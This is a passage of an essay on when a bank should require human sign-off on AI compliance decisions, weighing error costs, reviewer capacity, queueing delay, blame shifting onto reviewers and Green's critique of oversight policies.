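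Some models were better at choosing when to refer a question to a person if they were given the costs. If acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as a referral, a model should refer the question whenever its accuracy is below 75 per cent. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 65 per cent of the time without the costs, 76 per cent with them, and 87 per cent when it also reasoned for longer. A small model trained to do the calculation step by step chose almost perfectly, but only when the prompt included the accuracy. Otherwise it used a made-up figure and chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better.

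Even a well-calibrated model's confidence score doesn't account for a document the model hasn't read. If the model missed an annex, its confidence that a company has no hidden owner will be just as high as if it had read the annex and found nothing. Running the model again may only repeat the mistake. Better signals come from outside the model, such as an unprocessed page or a disagreement between two different methods.

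The bank can check confidence scores by grouping old files by score and comparing each group's scores with the results of blind review. This works for moderate probabilities, but to confirm that no more than 1 in 1,000 "very confident" clearances is wrong, the bank would need to review about 3,000 of them and find no errors. Most banks should therefore use confidence to rank files, not as a literal probability in the formula.

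### Stakes, novelty and reversibility

High stakes increase $L$, so a bank can justify reviewing a large shipping company at a level of risk it would accept without review for a village bakery. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports a simple version of this from Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm. AI handles routine decisions under fixed rules, while a person reviews exceptions and makes the final decision in legal, regulatory or ethical matters. This is a reasonable first sort, but it doesn't account for whether the reviewer can catch the errors in each group.

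Unfamiliar cases need separate treatment because the estimate of $p$ may be worthless for them. Yu and colleagues found that a risk score fitted on one river can underestimate risk on another. They therefore measured how far each new case lay from the training data. If it was further away than 95 per cent of the training cases, the system treated its chance of error as at least 50 per cent. At ten other river stations, this test flagged every case, so people had to review them all. Full review was the cheapest policy at eight of those stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

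A bank that enters a new country should expect the same thing. It can start by reviewing every file from that country, then reduce the share it reviews once it has measured the errors. A novelty test alone can't identify which of the new files are most dangerous.

Reversibility affects $L$ because catching an error today prevents only the harm that the bank could not undo later. The bank can sometimes make a decision more reversible instead of adding a reviewer. For instance, it could open an account with a transfer limit of $5,000 for the first three months and require a sign-off only to lift the limit. This would make the possible loss in those months much smaller and give the reviewer real transactions to look at. It doesn't work if the account's owner is under sanctions, because the bank may break the law by handling even a small payment.

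### More files can mean fewer catches

The formula treats $q$ as fixed, but $q$ depends on how many files each reviewer gets. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of people who approve the actions of AI agents, models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate. The best threshold for asking that reviewer therefore depends on the workload, and asking too often weakens the review as a safeguard.

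Suppose the bank reviews the 1,000 riskiest files, which contain 14 errors, and then adds the next 1,000, which contain 2. If the heavier load reduces the catch rate from 71 to 60 per cent, reviewers will catch 9 or 10 of the 16 errors, compared with 10 of 14 before. The bank would pay for twice as many reviews and catch no more errors. Before it lowers a threshold, it should hire more reviewers or remove some less useful files from the queue.

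### Delay

A sign-off also makes people wait. For one reviewer whose files arrive at random and vary in length, a standard approximation of the average wait is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \text{average review time}$$

where $u$ is the share of the reviewer's working time that the files take up. With 20-minute reviews, the average wait is 80 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, but more than six working hours at 95 per cent. A manager who tries to keep every reviewer fully occupied will therefore create long queues.

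Almost everyone in those queues is honest. If universal sign-off delays each company by two working days, at a cost to the company of $10 a day, the total is about $186,000 a year. This is as much as the reviewers' time costs, and it raises the break-even loss per error from about $29,000 to $52,000. A company that can't pay its staff until the account opens may lose far more than $10 a day. The bank doesn't pay for these delays directly, so they rarely appear in its budget.

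Reports with deadlines need different treatment. If a bank must report suspicious activity within 30 days and its investigation takes 26, a week's wait for a signature makes the report late, even if the signatory changes nothing. The bank can reduce this risk by sorting the queue by deadline instead of arrival and by naming a deputy for every signatory. It should also decide in advance what happens if nobody signs in time. It may be better to file a report unsigned and correct it later than to file it late, if the rules allow it. A new account should normally stay unopened, but a freeze on an existing account may need to expire unless a person renews it.

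Some delay is useful. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists "friction" among the reasons for requiring a person, because a person slows down automated decisions. If a faulty update starts refusing every company from one country, a queue gives staff time to notice. But an automatic limit on unusual numbers of refusals would give them that time without delaying every customer on ordinary days.

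### Blame without control

A person who signs a decision usually takes some of the blame if it goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can become unfair. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its designers.

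Her main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, a newspaper headline blamed it mainly on "human error".

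American news reports similarly concentrated on the pilots after an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had handed over control, and the pilots had reacted wrongly. But Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish points out that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover causes the accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. A software supplier that sells its output as "subject to human review" puts a bank's analyst in much the same position.

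Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public learned of these accidents, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame immediately after a highly publicised accident, and when they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. Someone who signed off on a decision will seem to have had that chance.

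Punishing the operator can also leave the fault in place. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. A confusing navigation system had let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system for its other destroyers.

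In the running example, an analyst who reviews all 9,330 clearances and catches 8 errors will still sign 12 wrong ones. If one of these companies turns out to belong to a sanctioned oligarch, investigators will find the analyst's name on the file, but not the name of the manager who allowed 20 minutes per file and knew from tests that reviewers miss most errors. The manager should therefore sign a separate document that states the workload, the measured catch rate and the number of errors the bank expects to miss. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term "human-in-command" for people who determine how an AI system works at a high level, and these people have most of the control.

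### The case for signing everything

One good argument for universal sign-off is accountability, since a refused customer can ask a named person for reasons and a supervisor knows whom to question. This is valuable if that person really made the decision. If they approved it in 20 minutes based on a summary, the customer will get a second-hand explanation of the model's output, and the supervisor will be questioning the wrong person.

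Deterrence also matters. People who expect to answer for a decision may read more carefully, as the flight simulations described earlier suggest, but they may also refuse more customers to protect themselves. If fear of blame raised wrongful overturns from 1 to 3 per cent and changed nothing else, the break-even loss would rise from $29,000 to about $41,000. If it also raised the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent, the break-even loss would fall to about $27,000. Deterrence that makes reviewers more cautious therefore helps only if it also makes them considerably more careful.

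Universal review may also deter criminals. A money launderer who learns that the bank reviews only companies with a recent change of owner can buy a company and wait until the change no longer counts as recent. But the bank can add a few hundred randomly chosen files to the queue, so that no company can be sure of avoiding review.

The most persuasive argument for requiring a sign-off is that it may be the last chance to stop irreversible harm, such as a payment to an account abroad. The potential loss may well justify reviewing every such action. The argument is much weaker for decisions that the bank can correct next week, and in either case a sign-off helps only if the reviewer notices the problem.

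### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight therefore makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use.

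Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. Because the court was worried about the score's errors and biases, it required a written warning and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, judges have to recognise its mistakes, and the evidence suggests that they do this badly. In his view, a judge's oversight gave the court little reason to trust a score it would not have trusted on its own.

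Green also argues that oversight shifts responsibility from those who chose the system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Better reviewers would not remove this objection entirely, because some systems would be unjust even without errors, and effective review would make them harder to oppose.

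One could reply that the evidence is less uniform than Green suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and cites cases in which operators caught automated errors. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. The trial in Nairobi also had good results, but there the AI checked the clinicians, whereas Green criticizes relying on people to check the AI.

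Crootof and colleagues agree that reviewers are often ineffective, but they identify nine roles for a person in the loop, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. A person may be there to explain a decision, to treat the customer with dignity, or to take over if the system fails. A bank can reasonably keep a sign-off for such reasons, but it should state which role the reviewer fills, judge the reviewer on that role, and not count the sign-off as protection against errors.

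Others object that a flawed system has even fewer checks without a reviewer. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, calls human oversight a necessary safeguard, though it describes the assumptions behind such oversight as problematic. Green doesn't propose simply removing people either. He wants public agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system.

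Green is right that an organisation that relies on reviewers should have to test them and show that they work before the system goes live, instead of waiting for critics to show that they fail. His claim that oversight creates false security is harder to apply to an organisation that measures and reports its results, because a board that reads "reviewers catch 40 per cent of wrong clearances" has little reason to overestimate the protection they give. His remedy also needs adapting for private companies. The public does not vote on a bank's software, so the bank's board and its supervisor could examine the written justification instead.

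### Alternatives to a sign-off

A bank that decides against a sign-off for some files still has other ways to find or prevent mistakes.

| Alternative | When it works | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later sampling | After the decision | Both kinds of error, including new ones | The first harm has already happened |
| Appeals | After a complaint | Wrong refusals | Nobody complains about a wrong clearance |
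| No AI in the decision | Before the decision | Avoids the AI's errors | People make errors of their own |

Reviewing a sample of files later doesn't delay anyone, and it mainly helps the bank correct the cause of an error. Suppose 6 of the 20 wrong clearances each year come from one faulty way of reading annexes. A blind review of 1,500 random files, at an hour each, costs $90,000. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors in those files, the bank has about an even chance of finding at least one of the six. The expected cost is about $30,000 for each error prevented in the following year, which is similar to the cost of universal sign-off. But the correction may keep preventing errors for years after that.

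The bank may be able to spend less on sampling by using AI for part of the work. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proposes a method that chooses, for each sampled item, an AI judgment, a human judgment, or an AI judgment that a person then verifies if the extra information is worth the cost. The method also decides when there is enough evidence to stop. The AI that checks the decisions should not be prone to the same errors as the AI that made them, or the sample results will look better than they are.

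Appeals cost little because reviewers look only at disputed files. Green objects that appeals burden people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain, and that a remedy may take a long time. Suppose the AI wrongly refused 100 sound companies. If 30 appealed and 24 won, 76 would still have no account. A bank should therefore not treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its refusals are right. It can make appeals more useful by giving the specific reason for each refusal and by sending each appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision.

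Sometimes it is better not to use AI for the decision at all. Green suggests basing this choice on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide with little human involvement, and too much may make the results worse. In the remaining cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm improves it. By this test, a bank can automate the 50 Percent Rule once it has checked the ownership figures, but a person should judge whether an owner's sale to his brother was genuine.

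Giving the decision back to people can lead to more mistakes. In the earlier invented test, people working alone cleared 40 of 200 bad companies, twice as many as the AI. A bank that removes AI from the decision can still use it to collect documents and fill in forms, or to check the analysts' decisions, as the clinics in Nairobi did.
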